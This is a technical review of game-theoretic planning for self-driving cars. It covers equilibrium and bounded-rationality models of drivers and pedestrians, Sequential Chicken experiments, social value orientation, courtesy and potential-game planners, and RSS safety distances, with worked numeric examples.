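Another approach treats neither vehicle as the leader. In *GTP-UDrive*, Naidia, Revilloud and colleagues (2024) ran such a planner on an experimental car at an intersection without traffic lights. For each pair of candidate paths, one per vehicle, the software adds up how much each vehicle could gain by changing only its own path. It then searches for a pair for which this sum is zero, which is a Nash equilibrium.

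Predicting another driver's behaviour from a game's equilibrium assumes that the driver has the payoffs the designers wrote down, calculates without error, and expects the car to do the same. Chicken also has more than one equilibrium, and the method doesn't determine which one to play. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities depend only on the other side's payoffs. If a pedestrian comes to fear a crash twice as much, the equilibrium changes how often the car yields but not how often the pedestrian waits, whereas real pedestrians would surely wait more often.

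Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested whether people play equilibrium strategies by linking a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Thirty-two pairs each met 40 times, and the researchers told both participants to imagine they were late for an important meeting. People differed widely. At the zebra crossing, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, however close the car was, and at the unmarked crossing three never went first.

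Two models based on the mixed equilibrium predicted these outcomes poorly. The best model used payoffs that reflected who had priority, and replaced the equilibrium with a gradual process that allowed for human error, in which each side revises its preferences and its guess about the other. Its typical prediction error was about 70% smaller than that of the baseline equilibrium model. Some of that gap reflects the baseline's cruder payoffs, but the improved payoffs still did much worse when the researchers solved for the equilibrium. An ordinary logistic regression that used only the type of crossing, the car's arrival time and the pedestrian's waiting time came second.

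Limited-depth reasoning, or "level-k", is one way to allow for it. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, a level-1 driver gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 driver gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In the game of chicken from the start of this report, suppose that level 0 always goes. Level 1 then yields (for 20 points rather than 0), level 2 goes (for 100 rather than 70), and level 3 yields again. The prediction flips with each level, so misjudging a driver's level by one gives the wrong prediction. The predictions also depend on what level 0 is assumed to do. A car that treats everyone else as a moving obstacle is a level-1 player.

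The most widely used allowance for error is noisily rational choice. People usually pick the better action, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If U(a) is the payoff from action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number λ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a perfect best response. Suppose that letting the car in costs a driver two seconds and that nothing else matters to them. With λ = 1 per second, the driver refuses 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, 73% of the time.

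The formula has two weaknesses. First, doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves the predictions unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish a driver with strong preferences from one who chooses carefully. Second, it makes disastrous mistakes almost impossible. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds and λ = 1, practically nobody should drive into one, yet people looking at their phones do. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that a player follows the model nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of two actions at random, so even a terrible action has a 5% chance of being chosen. This is closer to how distraction works, though 5% would be far too high for a real road.

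*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 models with the behaviour of 3,913 road users at a busy city intersection. An equilibrium model with noisy errors in the choice of manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, fit best, ahead of the models based on levels. The equilibrium models tested by Kalantari and colleagues left no room for mistakes, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Both studies indicate that a model of human driving needs an error term, but they do not settle whether the model should also assume an equilibrium.

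### Matching the game to the road

Surveys of game-theoretic planning tend to match games to road layouts. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, associate roundabouts with Stackelberg games. They suggest Stackelberg or Bayesian games for merging, and Bayesian games and level-k reasoning for junctions without lights. In Bayesian games, players are unsure of each other's payoffs. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews similar work on pedestrians, including a leader–follower model in which they can continue, slow down or step around the car. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes planners that combine such games with neural networks, and argues that none had yet brought the best predictors and planners together in a single game.

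In most of this work, researchers choose a game and then fit it to traffic data. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead looked in the data for signs of each game. They collected 11,879 interactions from six sets of recordings and noted when each vehicle's speed departed from what the road alone would explain. If both vehicles' speeds did so within 0.4 seconds of each other, the researchers called the changes concurrent, as expected in a simultaneous game. Otherwise they looked at which vehicle changed speed first.

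Depending on the dataset and the kind of encounter, 34% to 59% of interactions were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. In at least 80% of the sequential ones, the order stayed largely stable, which suits a leader–follower model. However, the proportions for the same kind of encounter could differ between datasets. Crossing-path conflicts were concurrent in 34% of cases at the German roundabouts and 55% in the nuPlan recordings. A designer therefore cannot choose the game from the layout alone, and a planner that fixes the roles in advance will often assign them wrongly.

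Li and colleagues report that about 41% of the pairs they could assess showed a response. In the other 59%, the supposed responder had already changed speed, and the count leaves out drivers who did nothing, so the figure does not show that most drivers ignore each other. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, faster than most drivers can see a move and brake for it. Many of these drivers were probably anticipating the move or reacting to something that both drivers could see. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of a speed change does not show how the driver decided on it.

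### Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced Sequential Chicken, a model of the approach to a crossing point, when a car and a pedestrian watch each other and can still change their minds. A single choice between yielding and going leaves this period out. The model divides both paths into boxes. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. A crash occurs if both end a turn in the last two boxes before the crossing point, numbered 0 and 1. Neither side can stop completely or swerve, and they can signal only by changing speed.

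The model measures payoffs in seconds. Yielding costs time, and U_crash is the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid a crash. If the car is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian x boxes, the value v(y, x) of the position is the pair of payoffs that they can expect from there:

v(y, x) = the equilibrium value of the game with these four outcomes

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
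|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car FAST | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each value depends on positions closer to the crossing point, so the computer starts at the end and works backwards.

The last position from which two equally distant players can avoid a crash is (3, 3). Let a turn last one second, so that going SLOW once costs half a second, and let a crash cost three seconds whenever it happens. If both go FAST, they reach (1, 1) and crash. If both go SLOW, they reach (2, 2), and every move from there leads to a crash, because neither can stop. If only one goes SLOW, the other passes safely in front. The payoffs, with the car's first, are:

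| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | −3, −3 | −0.5, 0 |
| Car FAST | 0, −0.5 | −3, −3 |

Suppose the pedestrian goes SLOW with probability q. The car's expected payoff is −3q − 0.5(1 − q) if it goes SLOW and −3(1 − q) if it goes FAST. These are equal when 5.5q = 2.5, so q is about 0.45. By symmetry, the car also goes SLOW about 45% of the time, and each side loses an average of 1.64 seconds. That loss then goes into the tables for the positions one and two boxes further back.

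Repeating the calculation gives the probability that each player yields on a given turn, if neither has gained an advantage so far:

| Boxes from the crossing point | 15 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash costs 3 seconds | 4% | 10% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| Crash costs 100 seconds | 27% | 50% | 59% | 59% | 50% |

With a crash penalty of three seconds, the probability of yielding rises steadily towards one half. Even-numbered distances follow the same trend less smoothly, because a player who yields there has to slow down twice to avoid the crash boxes. A higher crash penalty makes players yield much further out, so fewer encounters reach the dangerous end. Once only one player has yielded, the tie is broken and the player in front goes first.

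Fox and colleagues found that the chance of a crash cannot reach zero when position is the only signal, and suggested that other kinds of signal might reduce it.

### A crash worth three seconds

Researchers have estimated the crash cost from several experiments, with very different results. Camara and colleagues had eight pairs of people play Sequential Chicken as a board game, first for its own sake and then for chocolates. The players behaved as if a crash hardly mattered, and crashed more when playing for chocolates. In later studies described in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about three seconds. In virtual reality, people facing a simulated car behaved as if a crash were as bad as an almost infinite delay.

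Soni and Fox ran the first test of the model with a real self-driving vehicle. Each of 27 pedestrians walked 20 times across the path of OpenPodcar2, a small vehicle with one person on board. The vehicle tracked the pedestrian with a depth camera. Whenever the two were on course to collide, it used the model to choose SLOW or FAST every half second. Its controller counted a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay, a value based on the earlier studies.

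The recordings contain 572 moments of conflict. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. This split is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer each time the pedestrian went first and further away each time the vehicle did, which pushes the results towards an even split. The pattern of yielding is more informative. Between four metres and one metre from the crossing point, pedestrians became more likely to yield, much as the model predicts. In the last metre nearly all of them yielded, while the model predicts about half. The model does not allow stopping, which probably explains much of the gap, since a real pedestrian can stand still at the last moment.

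The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated a crash as equivalent to a three-second delay. Nobody would accept being run over to save three seconds, so the figure must measure something other than aversion to a real crash. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of walking pace, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match, so a collision would hardly have hurt. They also knew that the person on board could stop the vehicle, and some pushed ahead deliberately to test this. The instructions said that such a stop would leave them "dead", but the only consequence was a failed crossing.

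Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians were avoiding discomfort as well as impact. The model's two crash boxes cover 0.4 metres of the pedestrian's path, close to the 0.45 metres that the anthropologist Edward Hall gave as the limit of intimate space. A "crash" in the model can therefore mean that the vehicle came unpleasantly close. Pedestrians could plausibly accept a three-second delay to avoid that, and even people who think a collision impossible may dislike having a vehicle so near. However, the experiment can't separate this dislike from trust in the safety operator. The virtual reality results also complicate this explanation, because people there faced no physical danger and still treated a crash as a disaster. The vehicle's apparent speed and realism may matter more than whether it can hurt anyone.

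The 3-second estimate may partly reflect pedestrians exploiting the vehicle's caution. A vehicle that treats a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay starts yielding a long way out, as the table shows. Over 20 crossings, a pedestrian could notice this and learn to keep walking. The fitting procedure assumes that both sides give a crash the same weight and play the resulting equilibrium, so this confidence would appear in the fit as indifference to crashes. Comparing each person's early and late crossings would help to show how much exploitation contributed to the estimate.

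A designer should use the shape of the curve from this experiment but not its three-second figure. A controller built on the assumption that pedestrians would accept a crash to save three seconds would greatly overestimate how often they push ahead on a street with cars at 50 km/h.

### Negotiating without words

In Sequential Chicken, players can signal only by changing speed, but people on the road also nod, flash their lights and make a show of slowing down. Siebinga and colleagues argue that game theory suits such encounters badly because it assumes rational players, allows no communication and usually offers only a few discrete actions. Their criticism applies to many of the models that engineers use for driving, but not to game theory as a whole. Models with noisy choice relax the assumption of rationality, signalling games describe communication, and the planner of Naidia and colleagues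 chooses among continuous paths.

In their alternative, each driver has a plan, a belief about where the other will be over the next few seconds, and a threshold for acceptable risk. The drivers communicate their plans, if only by how they move, and each updates their belief accordingly. A driver changes plan only when the perceived risk exceeds the threshold, and first looks for a small change, such as braking a little harder. If that fails, they consider something different, such as accelerating to go first.

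In Siebinga and colleagues' model, one driver can take advantage of another without intending to. When two drivers approach a merge, the one with the lower risk threshold adjusts early. This reduces the risk for both, so the other driver never has a reason to slow down. A very cautious car would be the first to adjust in nearly every encounter. In simulation, the model produced plausible aggressive and conservative merges, but Siebinga and colleagues left the comparison with detailed human data for later.

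Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads* describes virtual bargaining, a modified form of game theory. The psychologists who developed it propose that people facing each other on a road work out what they would agree to if they could talk, and then act on it. This could explain why drivers at a narrow bridge often settle who goes first without signalling. To use virtual bargaining, a car would need to know what local drivers consider a fair agreement.

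### Working out who is about to cross

So far, everyone in a given model has had the same preferences. To represent an exploiter, the designer can add types. The car does not know a person's type, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action:

new probability of a type = old probability × P(action | type) / P(action)

Suppose ordinary pedestrians step off the kerb in front of a moving car in 20% of encounters, while opportunists, who count on the car to stop, do so in 80%. If one pedestrian in ten is an opportunist, the probability that someone who steps out is an opportunist is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. Now suppose the car, still far enough away to stop comfortably, briefly delays braking, and that opportunists then keep walking 90% of the time and ordinary pedestrians 30%. If this person keeps walking, the probability that they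 are an opportunist rises to 57%, and if they hesitate, it falls to 6%.

In a working system, these percentages would come from the noisy-choice formula, with different payoffs for each type. Visible behaviour can supply the starting probabilities. Camara and Fox describe a study that recorded 74 features of street crossings, such as head turns and the pedestrian's age group. It concluded that a car should drive normally until it has detected about seven to ten of these features, and then begin to negotiate.

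The car's own actions affect how much it learns about other road users. If it stops as soon as anyone approaches the kerb, both types of pedestrian will cross and it will learn almost nothing about them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) therefore have the car act partly to gain information. For example, it inches forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver will let it through. Its reward combines progress with the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the driver. This worked significantly better than passive observation in their experiments, but it also puts slight pressure on people, including those who did nothing to provoke it.

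The method can only classify people as one of the types on its list. A pedestrian with headphones who has not noticed the car will keep walking, as an opportunist would, and if the car responded by pressing forward, it would endanger someone less able to react. The car can reasonably use its estimate of a person's type to decide how long to wait for them, but it should be able to stop whatever that estimate is.

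A self-driving car usually starts from the same probabilities with each person it meets, even though that person may have met dozens of identical cars. A model of exploitation therefore also needs to include what people learn about the cars. Suppose a pedestrian begins by expecting a car to fail to stop one time in ten, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had watched ten cars. After seeing n self-driving cars all stop, they put the chance of failure at 1/(10 + n). With the payoffs used earlier, stepping out becomes worthwhile when that chance falls below one in 35, which happens after 26 stops. If the next car does not stop, the estimate rises to 2/37, or 5.4%, and the pedestrian needs to see 34 more stops before stepping out again.

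Someone who passes the same crossing twice a day could learn this much in two weeks, and faster with help from friends or the news. People seem to have learned this way about the autonomous minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. According to Camara and colleagues, once local people had learned that the vehicle stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. A model fitted to the first few days of such a service would not have predicted this behaviour.

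### Opportunists and adversaries

The car's delay does not enter an opportunist's payoff. An adversary, such as a saboteur who blocks the car on purpose, gains from the delay itself, so their payoff might be

U = −(own delay) + β × (car's delay),

where β measures how much the adversary values each second the car loses. This is a negative form of the weight that social value orientation gives to another person's outcome. If someone stands in front of the car for a minute, both lose 60 seconds. An opportunist, with β = 0, has no reason to do it, but anyone with β above 1 comes out ahead. Some pedestrians around the minibuses delayed them and their passengers just for fun. They may have enjoyed the game more than the harm, but the formula predicts the same behaviour either way.

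A small chance that the car will not yield deters opportunists but has little effect on adversaries, who are not trying to cross. A controller that treats every obstruction as opportunism will therefore keep searching for ways to make crossing less attractive, even when the person in the way is an adversary.

Treating everyone as an adversary also fails, because a car that had to be safe against any physically possible action could hardly pass an oncoming vehicle on an ordinary road, since that driver might swerve at any moment. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) assumes instead that people will always consider certain backup actions to avoid an accident, such as braking before they run into the car ahead. The software lets the car's usual controller drive while those actions would still prevent a crash, and overrides it when they would not. Opportunists fit this assumption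 well, because they want to go first but don't want to be hit. The safety guarantee fails if the other driver has fallen asleep, is on ice, or intends to crash.

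## Deciding how much weight to give other people's time and safety

A self-driving car's model of other road users may predict that a driver will brake if the car pulls out in front. Whether the car should make the driver brake depends on its objective, the quantity that its driving policy maximises. A selfish objective counts only the time, comfort and safety of the people in the car, while a cooperative one also counts what happens to everyone else, with a weight that somebody has to choose.

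### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's with an angle φ, called social value orientation. The person, or the car, maximises

U = cos φ × (own outcome) + sin φ × (other's outcome).

At 0° only one's own outcome counts. At 45° both count equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° only the other's counts.

Suppose a car in the main lane could slow down to let a driver in from a slip road. This would delay the car's passenger by 4 seconds and save the driver 10. The car yields if 10 sin φ is greater than 4 cos φ, which means tan φ must exceed 0.4 and φ must exceed about 22°. In general, tan φ is the most seconds of its passenger's time the car will give up to save the driver one second, so at 22° the limit is about 0.4 seconds.

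The answer depends on the estimate that the driver would save 10 seconds. If the driver would save only 5, the angle has to exceed 39°. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for simulating traffic, assumes that drivers generally can't observe each other's goals, and so can only take account of things like each other's safety and comfort. A car can detect that a driver is about to run out of road, but not that they are late for a hospital appointment.

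Negative angles describe competitive people, who want to do better than others. Such angles are dangerous in a car because at −45° only the difference between the two outcomes matters, so a crash that harms both sides equally counts as no loss. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), which trains a car to yield to pedestrians, keeps the angle between 0° and 90°.

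### Estimating the angle from driving

Other drivers have angles too, and estimating them can help a car better predict who will make room. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated these angles from how people drive. Their software first uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn from recordings what drivers generally value. For each candidate angle, it then computes the path a driver with that angle would take, assuming that everyone nearby is playing a Nash equilibrium. The most likely angle is the one whose path comes closest to the driver's actual path. Dropping back to open a gap suggests a prosocial angle, while holding speed suggests a selfish one.

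The researchers tested this on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101.

| How the software predicted each driver's path | Squared position error, relative to the first method |
|---|---|
| Other cars are obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| A game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| A game with the best single angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| A game with the angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.75 |

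The game alone reduced the error by only 5%, so most of the gain came from the angles. The errors are squared, so the 25% improvement is about 13% in distance. The software learned the drivers' values from the same collection of recordings, so it might do less well on another road.

The angle probably describes what a driver is doing at that moment rather than the driver's character. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the main lane seemed selfish at two seconds, more prosocial at five, and selfish again once the other car had merged. If the angle measured the driver's preferences, they would have changed twice within seconds, whereas *SocialTraj* (2025), another prediction method, assumes that preferences stay stable over short periods. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the others, perhaps only because their lane was ending.

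The estimate also becomes reliable only late in an interaction. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, it remained unreliable until the cars began to affect each other near the end of the lane. The angle is also only a ratio, so, as *SocialDriveGen* points out, it may not distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety including their own, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own.

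A self-driving car can also use its estimate of how selfish other drivers are to take advantage of the altruistic ones. In a simulated left turn, the car waited for two selfish drivers to pass and then turned in front of an altruistic one, who slowed down for it.

### Courtesy and altruism

Under the formula above, the car counts all of the other driver's delay, whatever caused it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes counting only the inconvenience that the car itself adds:

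car's total cost = own cost + w × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in a comparison case)

The weight w sets how much courtesy matters. The car receives a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than in the comparison case, but no reward for leaving them better off. In simulation, a courteous car left a larger gap when it merged in front of a driver, and merged behind if the driver was approaching fast enough.

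The result can depend heavily on the comparison case. The researchers simulated a driver who wants to turn right as the self-driving car comes from the left, and tried three comparisons: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as it was. Under the first two, the car slows down and lets the driver turn. Under the third, it goes first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. The third comparison therefore favours a car that was already driving assertively.

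*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the speed limit as the baseline and penalises the squared difference between it and the speed of the driver behind. A car that holds up that driver by driving slowly out of caution therefore counts as discourteous.

Human drivers seem to show some courtesy. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* fitted models of driving to 100 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on 53 others. The model with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones. The paper cautions, though, that people may not want cars to copy human driving, and that the right weight for courtesy is hard to set. Its car was also courteous to only one person at a time. In one simulation, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver it was being courteous to could pass.

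Altruistic rewards go further because they also reward the car for helping with delays it did not cause. Engineers mostly use them in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error in simulation. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) trains cars to open gaps for merging vehicles by partly rewarding them for other vehicles' progress. It argues that human altruism varies too much to rely on, so the self-driving cars should make the room. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the best angle for traffic as a whole is between pure selfishness and pure altruism. This makes sense, because a car at 90° gets no reward for its own progress.

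### Potential games

When several vehicles meet, each with its own objective, a planner has to find actions that suit all of them. This is easier in a potential game, where one shared function tracks every vehicle's incentives. If a vehicle gains 30 points by changing its own action, the function also rises by 30. Any point where no single vehicle can raise the function further is a Nash equilibrium, so the planner can search one function instead of a separate one for each vehicle.

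*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) shows which driving objectives can be represented by one shared function. Each road user's costs may include terms that depend only on its own actions, such as comfort or keeping to a desired speed, and terms that are the same for both members of a pair, such as a collision penalty. The shared function adds up the individual terms and counts each pair's term once. If the vehicles take turns choosing their best responses, every change lowers this total. With a finite number of actions, the process must end at an equilibrium.

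A collision rarely harms both sides equally. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) sets the collision penalty at 150 for a pedestrian and 100 for a vehicle. The method can still work if each side's losses are first divided by its own penalty.

The shared function does not measure how well everyone is doing. Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, is a potential game with this function:

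| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 0 | 30 |
| Car goes | 30 | 10 |

The two equilibria tie at 30, so the function doesn't determine who goes first. It also ranks mutual yielding lowest, even below a clash, although mutual yielding gives the players the most points in total (140). If both players had an angle of 45°, both would try to maximise that total, but a designer can set only the car's angle.

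Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* that maximising the shared function reconciles individual and collective interests, and that its unique maximum prevents deadlock. The chicken table shows that neither claim holds for all potential games. Their planner may still work well in practice, since vehicles seldom arrive in perfect symmetry.

The method adds two sets of weights and updates them as the vehicles move. The first measures how much each vehicle affects the others, so a vehicle in the middle of a junction counts for more than one that is leaving. The second estimates how much each human driver cares about their own progress and about avoiding conflict. The software predicts what the driver will do, compares the prediction with what they do, and adjusts the estimate.

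Fang and colleagues simulated a junction without traffic lights, running 100 trials for each mix of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. A trial succeeded if no vehicles crashed and all of them cleared the junction within 40 seconds. When self-driving cars made up 37.5% of the traffic, 93% of trials succeeded, compared with 79% with both kinds of updating switched off. When all the vehicles were self-driving, the figures were 99% and 96%. Collisions occurred in 1% of trials at the two lowest shares of self-driving cars and in none at higher shares. With the six rival methods, collisions occurred in 5% to 23% of trials at the lowest share.

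Having no crashes in 100 trials is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%, which would be intolerable on a street. The simulated human drivers were also based on only 79 interactions at one Shanghai junction. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023) had sorted the drivers' decisions in those interactions into aggressive, normal and conservative. Because each simulated driver's type was fixed, the simulations can't show whether people would learn to take advantage of the cars.

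The field test took place at a Tongji University site, with two or three real self-driving cars and several virtual human-driven vehicles. For comparison, the team first ran two cars on a start-up's commercial software alongside one human driver. All three accelerated towards the junction and braked after about ten seconds. The human driver then left first, and the safety drivers in the other two cars had to take over, at about 24 and 35 seconds. With the new planner, the vehicles got through a busier scene without deadlock. However, the human driver in that run received the planner's recommended speeds and at one point chose to follow them, so the comparison does not show the effect of the planner alone.

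In the same run, a virtual driver kept accelerating. The software classed it as aggressive and instructed a self-driving car to slow down until it had passed. Slowing down was safe, but the method chose it by giving the aggressive driver's progress more weight in the shared function. Anyone who discovers this has a reason to accelerate. A designer could avoid the problem by using separate numbers for how much a driver cares about their own progress, which the car needs for prediction, and how much weight the car should give that progress. This method uses one number for both.

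### Who sets the weight

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the car's angle, or that the angle could change with the situation, making the car more competitive during a merge. Leaving the choice to users is a problem because a low angle benefits the passenger while delaying or endangering strangers.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about the most extreme form of this conflict, in which a car must choose whom to sacrifice. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

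Participants were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. In a later survey, the median was 21 for a car that the government required to minimise deaths and 59 for an unregulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a requirement could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

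These are answers to hypothetical questions about very rare events, and a taxi passenger doesn't choose the software. But they show a problem with using one angle for both time and safety. If all lives count equally, a car sacrifices its passenger to save ten pedestrians at any angle above 6°, and to save three at any angle above 18°. A car set to 22°, which is enough to let in the merging driver, would also sacrifice its passenger for three pedestrians. Few people who choose a car that drives politely would expect that, so designers have good reason to set the weights on time and safety separately.

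Experiments on everyday dilemmas are more encouraging. Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella had 1,225 volunteers play computerised social dilemmas involving self-driving cars. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), people programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. The researchers had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to short-term rewards being less prominent when people decide in advance, which lets them give more weight to fairness. The effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports the same pattern, and in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups cooperated more when an artificial agent played on each person's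 behalf.

The two sets of results need not conflict. Bonnefon and colleagues compared the car people want for themselves with the car they want others to have, while de Melo's team compared programming with driving. Someone might drive at 10°, program their car at 25° and want everyone else's set to 45°. They would let the merging driver in when programming their car but not when driving, and would still ask more of others than of themselves. The stakes also differ, since it is easier to give up four seconds than one's life. De Melo suggests that everyday dilemmas may be more common than life-and-death ones.

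This makes a common standard for courtesy more promising than a law on sacrifice. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* also supports a common standard. For two of the five courtesy strategies it tested, traffic did better when all the cars were equally courteous than when the same average courtesy was spread unevenly. It also found that vehicles could benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic.

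### Generosity and exploitation

In the game of chicken, a car with a high enough angle yields whatever the other side does. If the other side yields, the car compares 70 cos φ + 70 sin φ for yielding with 100 cos φ + 20 sin φ for going, and yields at any angle above 31°. If the other side goes, the car yields at any angle from 0° up. The other side then does best by always going, as it would against any car known to yield every time. A more selfish car also yields to someone who has already committed to going, but it goes first when they hesitate, so pushing ahead is less certain to work.

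Drivers can also exploit the car at a merge. A driver leaves the queue, races up the lane that is about to end and asks to get in at the front. If this saves them 30 seconds, a car that loses 4 seconds by yielding lets them in at any angle above 8°. The driver who had no choice about merging saved only 10 seconds, and needed an angle of 22°. The queue-jumper gets in more easily because they have more to gain. A car that also counted the people behind it, and weighed everyone equally, would refuse the queue-jumper but also the ordinary driver, because ten cars that each lose 4 seconds lose 40 in total, more than either driver saves.

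An experiment with chatbots suggests that unconditional generosity can also fail to make people cooperate. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner. Participants who knew they were playing chatbots met a new one in each of ten rounds, much as a pedestrian meets different cars from the same fleet. Chatbots that always cooperated drew significantly less cooperation from people than human partners did. Chatbots instructed to be fair, balancing both sides' interests with a slight preference for their own, drew about as much as humans. The fair chatbots occasionally broke their promises, but they also talked differently from the others, so the experiment does not show that breaking promises helped. The results also may not apply to driving, because cars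 can't chat with drivers in this way.

One response is to remind people that delaying a self-driving car also delays its passengers. In *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines*, an experiment with 1,198 participants, people reciprocated more with machine partners when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. A visible passenger might have a similar effect.

The other response is to make the weight depend on people's behavior, giving less to those who push in, but the car will misjudge some of them. In the earlier example of a car that delays braking to test a pedestrian, someone who kept walking had a 57% chance of being an opportunist, so a car that gave such people less weight would misjudge 43 of every 100. Each refused merge also wastes six seconds overall, because the merging driver loses 10 and the car saves 4, and that loss is worthwhile only if it discourages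 people from pushing in later.

The errors would affect some people more than others. Merging drivers look more competitive than other drivers, so the car might treat people worse because their lane ends. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* measures social value orientation partly by comparing a person's speed with the human average, so a brisk walker could look more selfish than a slow one with the same attitude.

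These drawbacks are easier to accept if the car withholds only favours. For example, it can decline to open a gap for a driver who has raced past the queue, which delays that driver by a few seconds. If the driver pulls in anyway, the car should brake as hard as it would for anyone else.

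## Setting safety margins and deciding when to press ahead

A car might still take risks to save time even if its objective weights time and safety separately. Designers can avoid this by setting limits first and letting the driving policy pursue its objective only within them.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known set of limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The goal is a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The car could still be in a crash, because a car with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it.

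### The following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane, and the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes ρ seconds to react and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration while it reacts. The rear car will brake at b or harder, and it assumes that the front car will brake no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

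Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of travel at that speed.

When the gap falls below this distance, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. After its reaction time, the follower must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Since every dangerous situation starts from a safe gap, a car that always responds this way never runs into the leader. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for movement along the lane, using a theorem prover.

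The proof holds only while the assumptions do. A leader that hits a stalled truck stops much faster than 8 m/s². Each assumption also changes the gap:

| Change to the example | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to react | 56.5 m |
| The follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
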